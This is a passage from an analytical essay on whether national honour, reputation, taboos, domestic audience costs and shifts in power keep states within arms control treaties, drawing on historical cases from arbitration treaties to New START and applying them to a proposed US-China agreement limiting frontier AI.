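Before 1914, honour also gave governments a way to limit what they promised. Many signed treaties to settle disputes by arbitration, in which judges accepted by both sides give a binding ruling. The 1908 convention between Britain and the United States, held in the British foreign ministry's (FCDO) treaty archive, covers legal disputes but not those affecting "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either country. *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States*, an article from the period, defends the same exception in a dozen American treaties. The convention did not define honour, so a government that expected to lose a case could always claim its honour was at stake.

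Attempts to do without the exception failed in the US Senate. A treaty with Britain signed in January 1897 made no exception for honour and set out an elaborate appeals procedure instead. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*, senators amended the treaty until it had no real force and then rejected it, partly because of party politics and dislike of Britain.

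William Howard Taft tried again in 1911 with treaties that would have let Britain, France or the United States start arbitration even in a dispute about honour. A note printed with Taft's message to the Senate (1911) calls honour the most elastic of the old pretexts for war. The Senate approved the treaties by 76 votes to 3, but only after excluding whole subjects from them. *Arbitration Treaties*, a press report of March 1912, said officials thought the amendments had mangled the treaties so badly that they would probably never be offered to Britain or France. The treaties never took effect.

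Yet governments could settle disputes about honour when they wanted to. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and killed two fishermen. Russia and Britain sent the case to an international commission of inquiry, although the convention providing for such commissions reserved them for disputes involving neither honour nor vital interests. Russia paid the damages. The American jurist John Bassett Moore pointed out that few things could touch a government's honour more than foreign officials killing its people.

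If one party to an AI treaty asks to inspect a suspicious building, and the request amounts to calling the other government a liar, that government may refuse because of the insult, even if the building is empty. This is an argument for inspections that start automatically, and against any clause that lets a party refuse one on grounds as vague as honour.

### What honour requires, and of whom

The anthropologist Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, describes honour as a feeling, the conduct that expresses it and other people's judgement of that conduct. According to *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), the game theorist Barry O'Neill distinguishes personal honour, which means having certain good qualities, from social honour, which is a group's belief about whether someone has them. These qualities differ between cultures. They usually include keeping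 commitments, but also being willing to answer a wrong with force.

O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* applies game theory to insults, apologies, face and arms control agreements. O'Neill contrasts honour with virtue in a passage quoted in van der Elst's *Honor and American Security Strategy* (2020). A virtuous person behaves well even when nobody is watching, whereas honour depends "only on behavior commonly known to be publicly observed". Most of what O'Neill calls honour is therefore closer to reputation, and national honour is closer to what O'Neill calls virtue.

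Whether a breach is "commonly known" matters in practice. Two governments may both know about it, but if neither has mentioned it in public, the guilty one can stop without admitting anything. Dafoe and colleagues note that a humiliation does much less damage when witnesses don't know whether anyone else saw it. Washington first complained privately about Russia's forbidden cruise missile, so Moscow could have scrapped it quietly, but did not. After the public accusation a year later, scrapping the missile would have looked like a confession.

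O'Neill (2018), in *Mediating National Honour*, explains why disputes over honour get stuck. A negotiator whose concession is rejected loses nothing if only interests are at stake, but when honour is at stake, the offer itself shows a willingness to compromise it. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement is worth 2 to each side and that a government loses 3 if its offer is rejected. It should then make an offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 60%, so two governments that would both accept may each wait for the other to make an offer. A mediator can propose the compromise and hide who accepted it first, or collect both positions in secret and reveal them only once they are compatible. A joint commission for an AI treaty could do the same.

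People also don't feel bound by honour towards everyone. Van der Elst cites research on the anti-communist officers of the Russian civil war, who kept a strict code among themselves but felt no duty to treat the communists honourably, because the code didn't cover outsiders. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is mostly about AI systems, but it notes that Europeans in North America broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. If American and Chinese leaders don't see each other as people to whom honour is owed, or if one side gains overwhelming power, their sense of honour may not protect the treaty.

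The evidence that honour makes leaders fight is stronger than the evidence that it makes them keep treaties. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, where, according to much research, people put more weight on answering insults. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compared how the United States behaved in international disputes under Southern and other presidents. Under Southerners, disputes were twice as likely to involve American force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. The number of presidents is small, and Southerners differed from the others in more than their views on honour, though the pattern held in many matched comparisons. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) also compared the same leaders at different times and found that early in their terms they behaved as people trying to build a reputation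 would. A president concerned with honour might punish a treaty breach more reliably, but would also find it harder to overlook an ambiguous one.

### What a bad name costs

Reputation has a more developed theory than honour. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that states care only about their own interests. A state with a good record can get more from its partners in the next agreement because they expect it to deliver. If it breaks a promise, future partners will offer less, demand more safeguards or refuse to deal with it. The state complies when those losses outweigh what it would gain from the breach. Guzman accepted that, under his theory, reputation should matter least where the stakes are highest, as in arms control and the laws of war.

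In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argued against relying on reputation to make states keep their promises. They said that a state has several reputations, because its partners ask why it broke a promise and whether the same reason would apply to their own agreement. If a government misses an environmental target because its factories are old, trade negotiators learn very little about whether it will honour a tariff cut.

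Whether concern for reputation keeps a state in a treaty can depend on which of its partners react to a breach. Suppose a state would gain 2 units by breaking an arms treaty, and its other agreements are worth 20 units to it, including 4 from security agreements. If the breach makes every partner offer 15% less, the state loses 3 units and is better off complying. If only its security partners offer less, it loses 0.6 units and is better off breaking the treaty.

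Military alliances offer a test of whether reputation matters, because governments sometimes break these promises to fight. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), Douglas Gibler treated a record of keeping or breaking alliances as belonging to the leader who earned it, not permanently to the state. He found that a leader's record affected both the chances of forming later alliances and involvement in later disputes, so breaking an alliance did have harmful consequences. Michaela Mattes (2012) found that when a prospective partner had a history of violations, states of similar strength tended to add terms that gave a violator more to lose. A bad reputation may therefore lead to a stricter treaty rather than no treaty.

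These results fit both Guzman and his critics. Broken alliances affected later alliances, but neither study shows that they affected trade, which is a different field. If a reputation belongs to a leader, it is lost when that leader leaves office, and an AI treaty meant to last a decade would outlast at least one American presidency. States also choose allies that have their own reasons to fight beside them, so an ally's reliability may reflect its interests more than its concern for its reputation.

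Much of the debate among political scientists about reputation concerns resolve, a state's willingness to stand its ground, rather than its record of keeping promises. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes Saddam Hussein, who inferred from the American withdrawal from Lebanon that the United States could not bear casualties. The 2003 invasion showed that he was partly wrong, but he had clearly judged the United States by its past behaviour. A treaty needs states to have a reputation both for keeping promises and for responding when others break them.

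The largest difficulty for AI treaties is that a state may no longer need a good reputation if its breach succeeds. Take the first prisoner's dilemma, where cheating alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose a cheating state has a 75% chance of being exposed, and that the damage to its reputation would then lower its payoff by 4. Its expected loss is 3, which reduces the value of cheating to 2, so even a state without honour complies. But a state with a decisive lead would not need anyone's trust. If the breach has a 50% chance of producing such a lead, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and cheating is worth 3.5. In this example, a state without honour does better by cheating once the chance of a decisive lead exceeds one in three, even if the lead adds nothing to the original payoff of 5.

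### Do taboos hold when they are expensive?

Some promises seem to hold because people feel that a decent government does not do certain things. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald tried to explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against countries that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains American restraint towards the Soviet Union better than it explains restraint in Vietnam, where the United States lost. Tannenwald argued that officials came to see nuclear use as illegitimate and stopped treating it as an ordinary option. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the "false distinction" that set nuclear weapons apart from others, which suggests that the distinction was already limiting his choices.

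Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced the special stigma on gas partly to the Hague conference of 1899, where states banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before armies had used them in war. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, it used cylinders, and its defenders argued that the ban covered only shells. Price thought that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited military value explained why governments singled it out, since they accepted other weapons that were just as cruel or just as limited.

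The taboo is one of several explanations for why nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945. American commanders in Korea and Vietnam had few good targets for them and worried about Soviet or Chinese intervention. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives more weight to reputation. In this account, leaders hold back because the world would condemn them and because they don't want to set a precedent, so a country that could use the weapon in secret would have less reason to refrain. Tannenwald's taboo is closer to honour once officials have absorbed it. Nobody can set off a nuclear weapon over a city in secret, so the record of non-use can't show whether reputation or honour held leaders back.

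In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used a survey experiment to test how averse Americans are to using nuclear weapons. Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, with about the same death toll either way. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied between groups. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike's chance was also 90%, and about half did when it was 45%.

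In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to read about a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The president could continue a ground invasion, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city.

| Attack on the city | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Respondents who preferred it to the invasion |
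|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2,000,000 | About 48% |

The first two rows have the same number of deaths, so the difference between them reflects aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. That aversion changed the answer of about one respondent in nine. The effect is real but far weaker than a taboo, which should make an act unthinkable whatever it achieves.

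These results don't refute Tannenwald, whose evidence comes from officials. People answering a questionnaire bear no responsibility for the decision, and the stories did not describe a president who had promised not to use the weapon. But the results make it risky to assume that voters would stop a leader who wanted to break the taboo. Taboos can also weaken when governments feel threatened, as several European states showed when they left the landmine ban.

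McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, proposes a similar stigma for the most dangerous uses of AI, but recognises that governments would struggle to agree on which of AI's many uses to condemn, and that developers can copy AI far more easily than a nuclear weapon. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military dangers, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing. People can picture a machine launching a nuclear missile on its own, and most would find it repugnant. A ceiling on capability is a poor candidate for a taboo because a training run that uses slightly more compute than a treaty allows looks like any other.

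### Would voters punish a breach?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they go back on their word. Michael Tomz measured this effect in 2007 by describing a foreign invasion to American adults. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, even though the invaded country received no help in either version.

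Stephen Chaudoin, in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), asked Americans about trade restrictions and told some of them that the restrictions would violate an international agreement. The information mattered mainly to people without a strong opinion about trade. Those who already favoured or opposed restrictions largely ignored it. If the same holds for AI, voters who want a limit would object to exceeding it with or without a treaty, and voters who want faster progress would forgive the breach.

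Alliances produce a stronger reaction. In experiments published in 2021, Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were much more willing to defend a country if the United States had promised to do so. Respondents worried about their country's reputation but also felt morally obliged to keep the promise, so the public has some concern for honour as well as reputation. The commitment made the biggest difference when intervention was costly and the United States had little at stake. But an AI treaty would be a promise to a rival rather than a friend, and a president who broke it could tell voters that the rival was about to do the same.

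Leaders in one-party states also have audiences. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China on its territorial disputes and found that citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but showed some approval for vague and empty tough talk. So Chinese leaders may lose public approval for looking weak before a rival, which is different from losing it for breaking a promise. The risk of looking weak could also make it harder for them to admit a mistake to foreign inspectors.

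Voters can punish a government for breaking a treaty only if they know about it. An elected government might find it harder than an unelected one to hide a large project from journalists, courts and opposition politicians.

### Telling honour from interest

The clearest sign of honour would be a government keeping a promise even though it could have gained by breaking it and expected nobody to find out. Historians would find almost no evidence of such a case, because no breach occurred and the government may never have recorded that it considered one.

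Leaders' statements about honour are weak evidence of why states keep promises. In 1914 the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told Parliament that Britain was fighting Germany partly to fulfil its treaty obligation to Belgium, which he compared with a private debt of honour. In 1839 Britain had promised to uphold Belgian neutrality, and it did go to war, with enormous losses. But it also had a strong interest in keeping a hostile great power away from the ports facing its coast. The treaty helped to persuade hesitant ministers and the public, but we cannot know whether Britain would have gone to war without it.

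Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, discuss a similar puzzle from the same summer. On 24 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned fellow ministers that abandoning Serbia would cost Russia its prestige and its place among the great powers. Jonathan Renshon, whose book the roundtable reviews, interprets this as concern for status. Jack Levy, with William Mulligan, interprets it as fear that the balance of power would shift, and notes that when Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he emphasised that balance and said little about honour.

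Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they do not know about. To end the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy privately assured Moscow that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they were gone by the following April. Few Americans knew of the promise. But Soviet leaders would have noticed if he had broken it, and the missiles were obsolete, so the case shows only that Kennedy kept a promise that was easy to keep.

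Laboratory experiments can separate honour from reputation in a way that history cannot. In a 2008 study, the economist Christoph Vanberg let pairs of anonymous people exchange messages before one of them decided whether to share money. Many promised to share. Vanberg then secretly gave some of the deciders a new partner, to whom someone else had made the same promise. Of those who still faced the person they had promised, 73% kept their word, but only 54% of those facing a stranger with the same expectations were as generous. Nobody could build a reputation in the game, so the difference suggests that people value keeping their own word. The sums were small, though, and a leader who decides for a whole country may feel a stronger duty to its citizens than to a foreign promise, as the Soviet leaders who signed the germ-weapons ban while secretly breaking it evidently did.

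Honour is also of limited use to a treaty if the other side can't see it. Suppose that in the first prisoner's dilemma a breach costs an honourable government 3, but racing against a rival that has itself cheated costs no honour. The government is then in the assurance game described earlier, where it needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will comply. A rival without honour always cheats. So if two honourable governments each see only a 40% chance that the other is honourable, both race. (A government that felt bound whatever its rival did would keep to the limits, and a dishonest rival could exploit it.)

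Solemn statements do little to raise that 40%, since a government planning to cheat would make them too. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares the problem to buying a used car. A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad has no reason to believe even an honest seller, however strongly the seller promises. States can send more useful signals by taking steps that a cheat would be reluctant to take, such as accepting inspections early or giving up something valuable before the other side does.

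### Does Beijing intend to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), the American writers Dodge and Hochberg claim that China wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese laboratories ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from anything that slows everyone else while it speeds up.

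Their evidence about China's own record comes from trade, where they write that Beijing takes the benefits of agreements and uses its national power to prevent other countries from enforcing the obligations. Their arms control examples are Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an American AI model against about thirty targets. That campaign is a good reason to guard AI laboratories, but spying doesn't violate any arms control treaty, and other great powers do it too.

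China's critics can also point to promises outside trade that they say it broke. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for fifty years after the 1997 handover. Britain regards the security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 as a clear breach, which China denies. In 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, although it had joined the convention that provided for the tribunal. In 2015 China agreed with Barack Obama not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Intrusions fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium at a site that international inspectors could not visit.

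Other parts of China's record are better. A 2018 Cato Institute study by James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu found that in nearly every completed World Trade Organization case against China, the country had moved at least some way towards opening its market. After the sale of the magnets, Beijing promised to stop helping uninspected nuclear sites, and it later agreed to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), by Evan Medeiros, describes China's gradual tightening of its export policies, much of it under American pressure. China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, when it signed the test ban treaty. The State Department raised doubts in 2020 about activity at the Chinese test site but published no proof of a nuclear explosion.

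Chinese officials could make a similar list about the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States rejected the court's jurisdiction and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Dodge and Hochberg are right that American institutions make secret cheating harder, but a foreign government also has to consider whether the next president will keep the promise.

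China's record looks much as Downs and Jones would expect. It has often complied, at least partly, where the issue was commercial and a partner could retaliate, and resisted where it thought sovereignty or territory was at stake. A ceiling on frontier AI would be closer to the sovereignty and territory cases, which supports the critics. However, China has never joined a treaty that capped its nuclear arsenal, so neither side can cite a case of it keeping or breaking a deep limit on its main weapons.

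A country that is behind in AI has a reason to want a pause that both sides honour, because the leader gives up more progress. Being behind therefore doesn't prove that a country intends to cheat. With that motive, China could sincerely support a limit until it caught up, but be a much less reliable supporter afterwards.

Even if the charge is correct and Beijing puts no value on its word, a 50% chance of detection in time for the other side to respond would still deter it in the first prisoner's dilemma. The charge is therefore most damaging to promises that nobody can check, such as the November understanding on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is also impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign and leave nothing for an inspector to see. That is a strong objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training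 compute.

Their policy also depends on keeping track of compute. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, remote access to them and even the chips "already in the wild", yet they argue that compute does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings. They concede that smugglers evade current controls. But if American officials could trace chips well enough to make the policy work, treaty inspectors could use many of the same records.

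## Why do treaties end when nobody has been caught cheating?

Most arms control treaties let a party leave lawfully, often after three or six months' notice, so a government that no longer wants the limits has no need to cheat. In the four-outcome table, a state that cheats in secret hopes for T, while one that leaves openly should expect something closer to R, because its rival is then free to race as well. A state has a reason to leave once R looks better than C by enough to outweigh the diplomatic damage of leaving. Inspectors reduce the temptation to cheat but do almost nothing to keep C above R, and the burden of their visits slightly lowers C.

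Perkovich, in *No Losers*, observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for a government without competing parties, independent organisations or a free press. He also argues that either can result when the balance of forces shifts against one party after it signs, because that party will look for a way out of the limits.

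### From battleships to landmines

The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States had. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers and smaller warships. Many Japanese naval officers thought these terms were unsafe and humiliating. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few weeks after he pushed the London treaty through. By 1934 opponents of the treaties had forced many of their supporters out of the navy. That March the United States decided to build its neglected fleet up to the limits, which would reduce Japan's actual share. Japan demanded equality, Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required.

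National honour worked against the naval treaties, because Japanese officers cared more about Japan's rank than about keeping its word. The threat of an arms race should still have deterred them, but it no longer did. The treaties' Japanese supporters had argued that the limits mainly held back the United States, whose industry was far larger. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%.

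The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on a fear that Lyndon Johnson described in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Perkovich quotes his warning that if one country built missile defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and both would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. By December 2001, when George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, American officials no longer feared such an arms race, and they wanted interceptors against the few missiles that North Korea or Iran might launch. Russia was complying with the treaty and was too poor to build many more missiles.

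Vladimir Putin called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. Putin's larger response came almost sixteen years later, in March 2018, when he presented new nuclear weapons meant to get past American defences and linked them to the withdrawal. The prospect of retaliation that late can hardly deter a president, who will have left office by then.

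The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had unusually thorough inspections, which had given Washington good evidence of Iran's compliance by the time Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018. He thought that compliance was worth too little, because the deal did not cover Iran's missiles and some of its nuclear limits would expire. He expected economic pressure to produce a better deal, which Perkovich calls a delusion. Iran could not answer American sanctions with sanctions of its own, so it retaliated mainly by enriching more uranium. It waited a year before exceeding the deal's limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed 3.67% and weapons typically use about 90%.

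New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Russia said it would still keep to the limits. Washington responded by withholding some of its data. For the treaty's last three years, the limits therefore depended on reciprocity without inspections. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times.

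New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either party withdrawing, because its text allowed only one extension of up to five years, which they had already used. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a replacement.

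When those six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", because they would need long expert work. The Korea Times noted that the three presidents who met in Shenzhen in November announced no plans for arms control talks.

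China's build-up makes it harder for the United States and Russia to agree on a successor treaty. Perkovich explains that the United States thinks it needs enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time, but Russia would respond to any American build-up aimed at China. A limit that two rivals once accepted may no longer suit either of them when a third country that isn't bound by it is rapidly building weapons.

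Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. None of them accused another member of cheating. Russia had never joined the ban and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so the ban bound the five states but not the neighbour they feared. They had accepted this when the danger seemed remote, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. A member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends, so the five had to leave in peacetime to be free to use mines in a war.

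The landmine ban still has more than 160 members, and many of them have little use for mines. Fear of invasion outweighed the stigma on mines in the states that had the most to lose by giving them up.

### Shifting power and new technology

*War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, explains how a shift in power can make rivals fight even if both can see that a settlement would be better. The rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more, so the declining state may attack while it still has the advantage. Powell was writing about war, but the same problem can destroy an arms treaty.

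Suppose a leader and a follower make a treaty for two periods, and mutual restraint gives them 6 to divide in each period. If the leader races at once, it gets 5 in all and the follower gets 1. Splitting equally in both periods would give each of them 6, so both would prefer that to a race. But the follower will have caught up by the second period, and the leader expects it to demand terms that leave the leader with only 1. The treaty is then worth 3 + 1 = 4 to the leader, less than the 5 from racing, so it races. The follower would gladly promise now to keep the equal split, but nothing would hold it to that promise later.

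The follower can save the treaty by offering the leader better terms at the start. If the leader gets 4.5 in the first period and 1 in the second, it stays because its total is 5.5. Powell found that this remedy fails when power shifts so far and so quickly that the rising state can't offer enough in advance. If racing at once were worth 8 to the leader, it would leave even if it were offered all 6 of the first period's value, because the 1 that followed would bring its total to only 7.

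Countries could watch a rival's naval strength change over the years it took to build a battleship, but AI might shift power within months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that American AI models lead China's by perhaps eight months. Its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or shrink, or whether China would see it as decisive, and so doubts that Beijing would accept such intrusive terms. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That is true, but both countries must want an agreement at the same time and keep wanting it as their positions change.

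Under Plan A, the two countries would share research, so the plan itself would change which of them benefits. Friedman argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but would be very hard to accept in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In Powell's terms, the United States would give up its lead at the start in return for promises China would have to keep later. China could be required to make a concession first, such as handing over something valuable or accepting a lower limit on compute, but by Friedman's reasoning that would be hard to accept in Beijing.

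New technology can have a similar effect when a treaty defines its limits by what existed at the signing. The limits may later block something one side badly wants, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, or fail to cover a new danger. Perkovich adds that it is hard to say what would be a fair trade because many newer military technologies have several uses. Computer code, for example, can be used for spying, propaganda or an attack on an enemy's forces.

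The *AI 2040* scenario includes a dispute in which nobody cheats. In 2031 a Chinese company openly reports progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want a ban, partly because they test models before release and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

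Plan A's threat to destroy data centres would discourage open withdrawal as well as cheating, because it lowers R for both countries, though perhaps not equally. The same critic points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain an advantage if both sides lost them. China might also fear that an unstable American president would end the deal over something unrelated to AI.

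### Entering by two thirds, leaving by one signature

A new government can leave an agreement even if the balance of power and the technology have not changed. This is particularly easy in the United States. A president needs the support of two thirds of senators to ratify a treaty, but George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking them. The Iran deal was even easier to leave, because Barack Obama had made it a political agreement and never sent it to the Senate.

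Other agreements stall between signature and ratification. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, in *Signed but Not Sealed*, studied this gap in 128 arms control agreements as part of an April 2026 research project at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In their data, about a quarter of the states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, had not ratified it. The share was 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. (More recent United Nations records show smaller gaps for both.)

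The researchers tested whether three features of a treaty's design predict the size of the gap: the number of ways to verify compliance, whether it has dispute procedures, and whether it has two parties or many. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, so there was no sign that inspections put states off ratifying.

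That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, but the test could easily miss a real effect. Most of the gap comes from a handful of agreements, and the number of verification methods is a rough measure of how intrusive they are. The data also leave out treaties that governments refused to sign, which is where strict inspections would probably deter them most.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that domestic politics explains the gap, basing this on earlier research and individual cases rather than their own statistics. In the United States the obstacle is often the Senate, while in China it seems to be strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. Delay adds to the risk in every country because a new government may take office before ratification. The researchers see the same pattern in AI policy. Joe Biden's successor cancelled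 his 2023 executive order on AI less than two years after it was issued, and companies that made voluntary AI commitments to the White House complied with 53% of them on average.

An unratified treaty can still restrain states, as SALT II did. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Senate rejected it in 1999, but the country kept to the testing halt it had begun in 1992. The failure to ratify still weakened the treaty. It can't take effect until 44 named states, including the United States, have ratified it, so no member can yet demand an on-site inspection under it. And in 2023 Russia revoked its own ratification, saying it was matching the American position.

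Friedman suggests starting an AI agreement with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, a withdrawal period and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Such laws would make it harder for a new president to drop the limits overnight, but they wouldn't stop a determined government with a majority in Congress. A narrow agreement would also do less to prevent the dangers that the larger proposals are meant to address.

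### When political change makes an agreement possible

Political change can also help rivals reach an agreement. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals are more likely to agree when domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, makes each less sure of what the other will do.

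She describes two routes to an agreement, which she calls hedging and risking. States that already trust each other often rely on informal restraint. If upheaval makes them less certain, they hedge by writing the agreement down and adding light checks, such as exchanges of information. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing. If upheaval raises the chance that the rival is sincere, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

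Inspections are less attractive to a state that is already certain its rival will comply, or certain it will cheat. For example, suppose, as in the earlier table, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, a race 1 and restraining itself alone −4. Inspections reduce its payoff by 0.5 and reveal cheating early enough for the state to race too.

| Chance that the rival would comply | No agreement | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
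|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −3.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.65 | 2.4 |

At 10% the state prefers to race. If upheaval in the rival country raises the chance to 50%, an inspected agreement becomes worthwhile, although an uninspected one would still be worse than racing. At 95% the state would rather skip inspections and save their cost, but if its confidence falls to 80% it is better off adding them.

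Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, American officials met Ronald Reagan in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and therefore how much inspection the treaty needed. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two countries signed the treaty that December, and it included the intensive inspections that Vaynman's theory would predict.

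The INF case also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a real change of mind. In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating the missiles, partly, Perkovich writes, to win support in Congress for spending on new weapons. The Soviet government surprised Washington by accepting six years later. Gorbachev may have mattered more because he wanted deep cuts than because Americans were unsure of him. In the table, moving from 10% to 50% likewise makes the state both less certain about its rival and more optimistic about it.

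In a comment on Vaynman's book, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, concludes that governments should look for openings for agreement during rapid change and mistrust. For AI, an election in Washington or a change of leadership in Beijing could provide one. But such an agreement would have to survive the next upheaval. It may also end once a new leader's intentions become clear, if uncertainty about them made the agreement possible.

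### What does a 48% chance of decline mean?

The AI Futures Project expects a long agreement to be fragile. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project rejected a complete shutdown of AI development partly because such a deal would be unstable over time. Friedman reports that the project estimates a roughly 48% chance of Plan A collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, but he doesn't explain how it reached that figure. The estimate may have changed since, because the project was still updating its supplements in late September, according to a column by the company Timewell.

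If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year, or 28% over the first five. But the risk probably rises around elections. Suppose the deal took effect in 2029 and only a new American president could end it. The following ten years would include two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036. For the total risk to reach 48%, each election would need about a 28% chance of producing a president who abandoned the deal.

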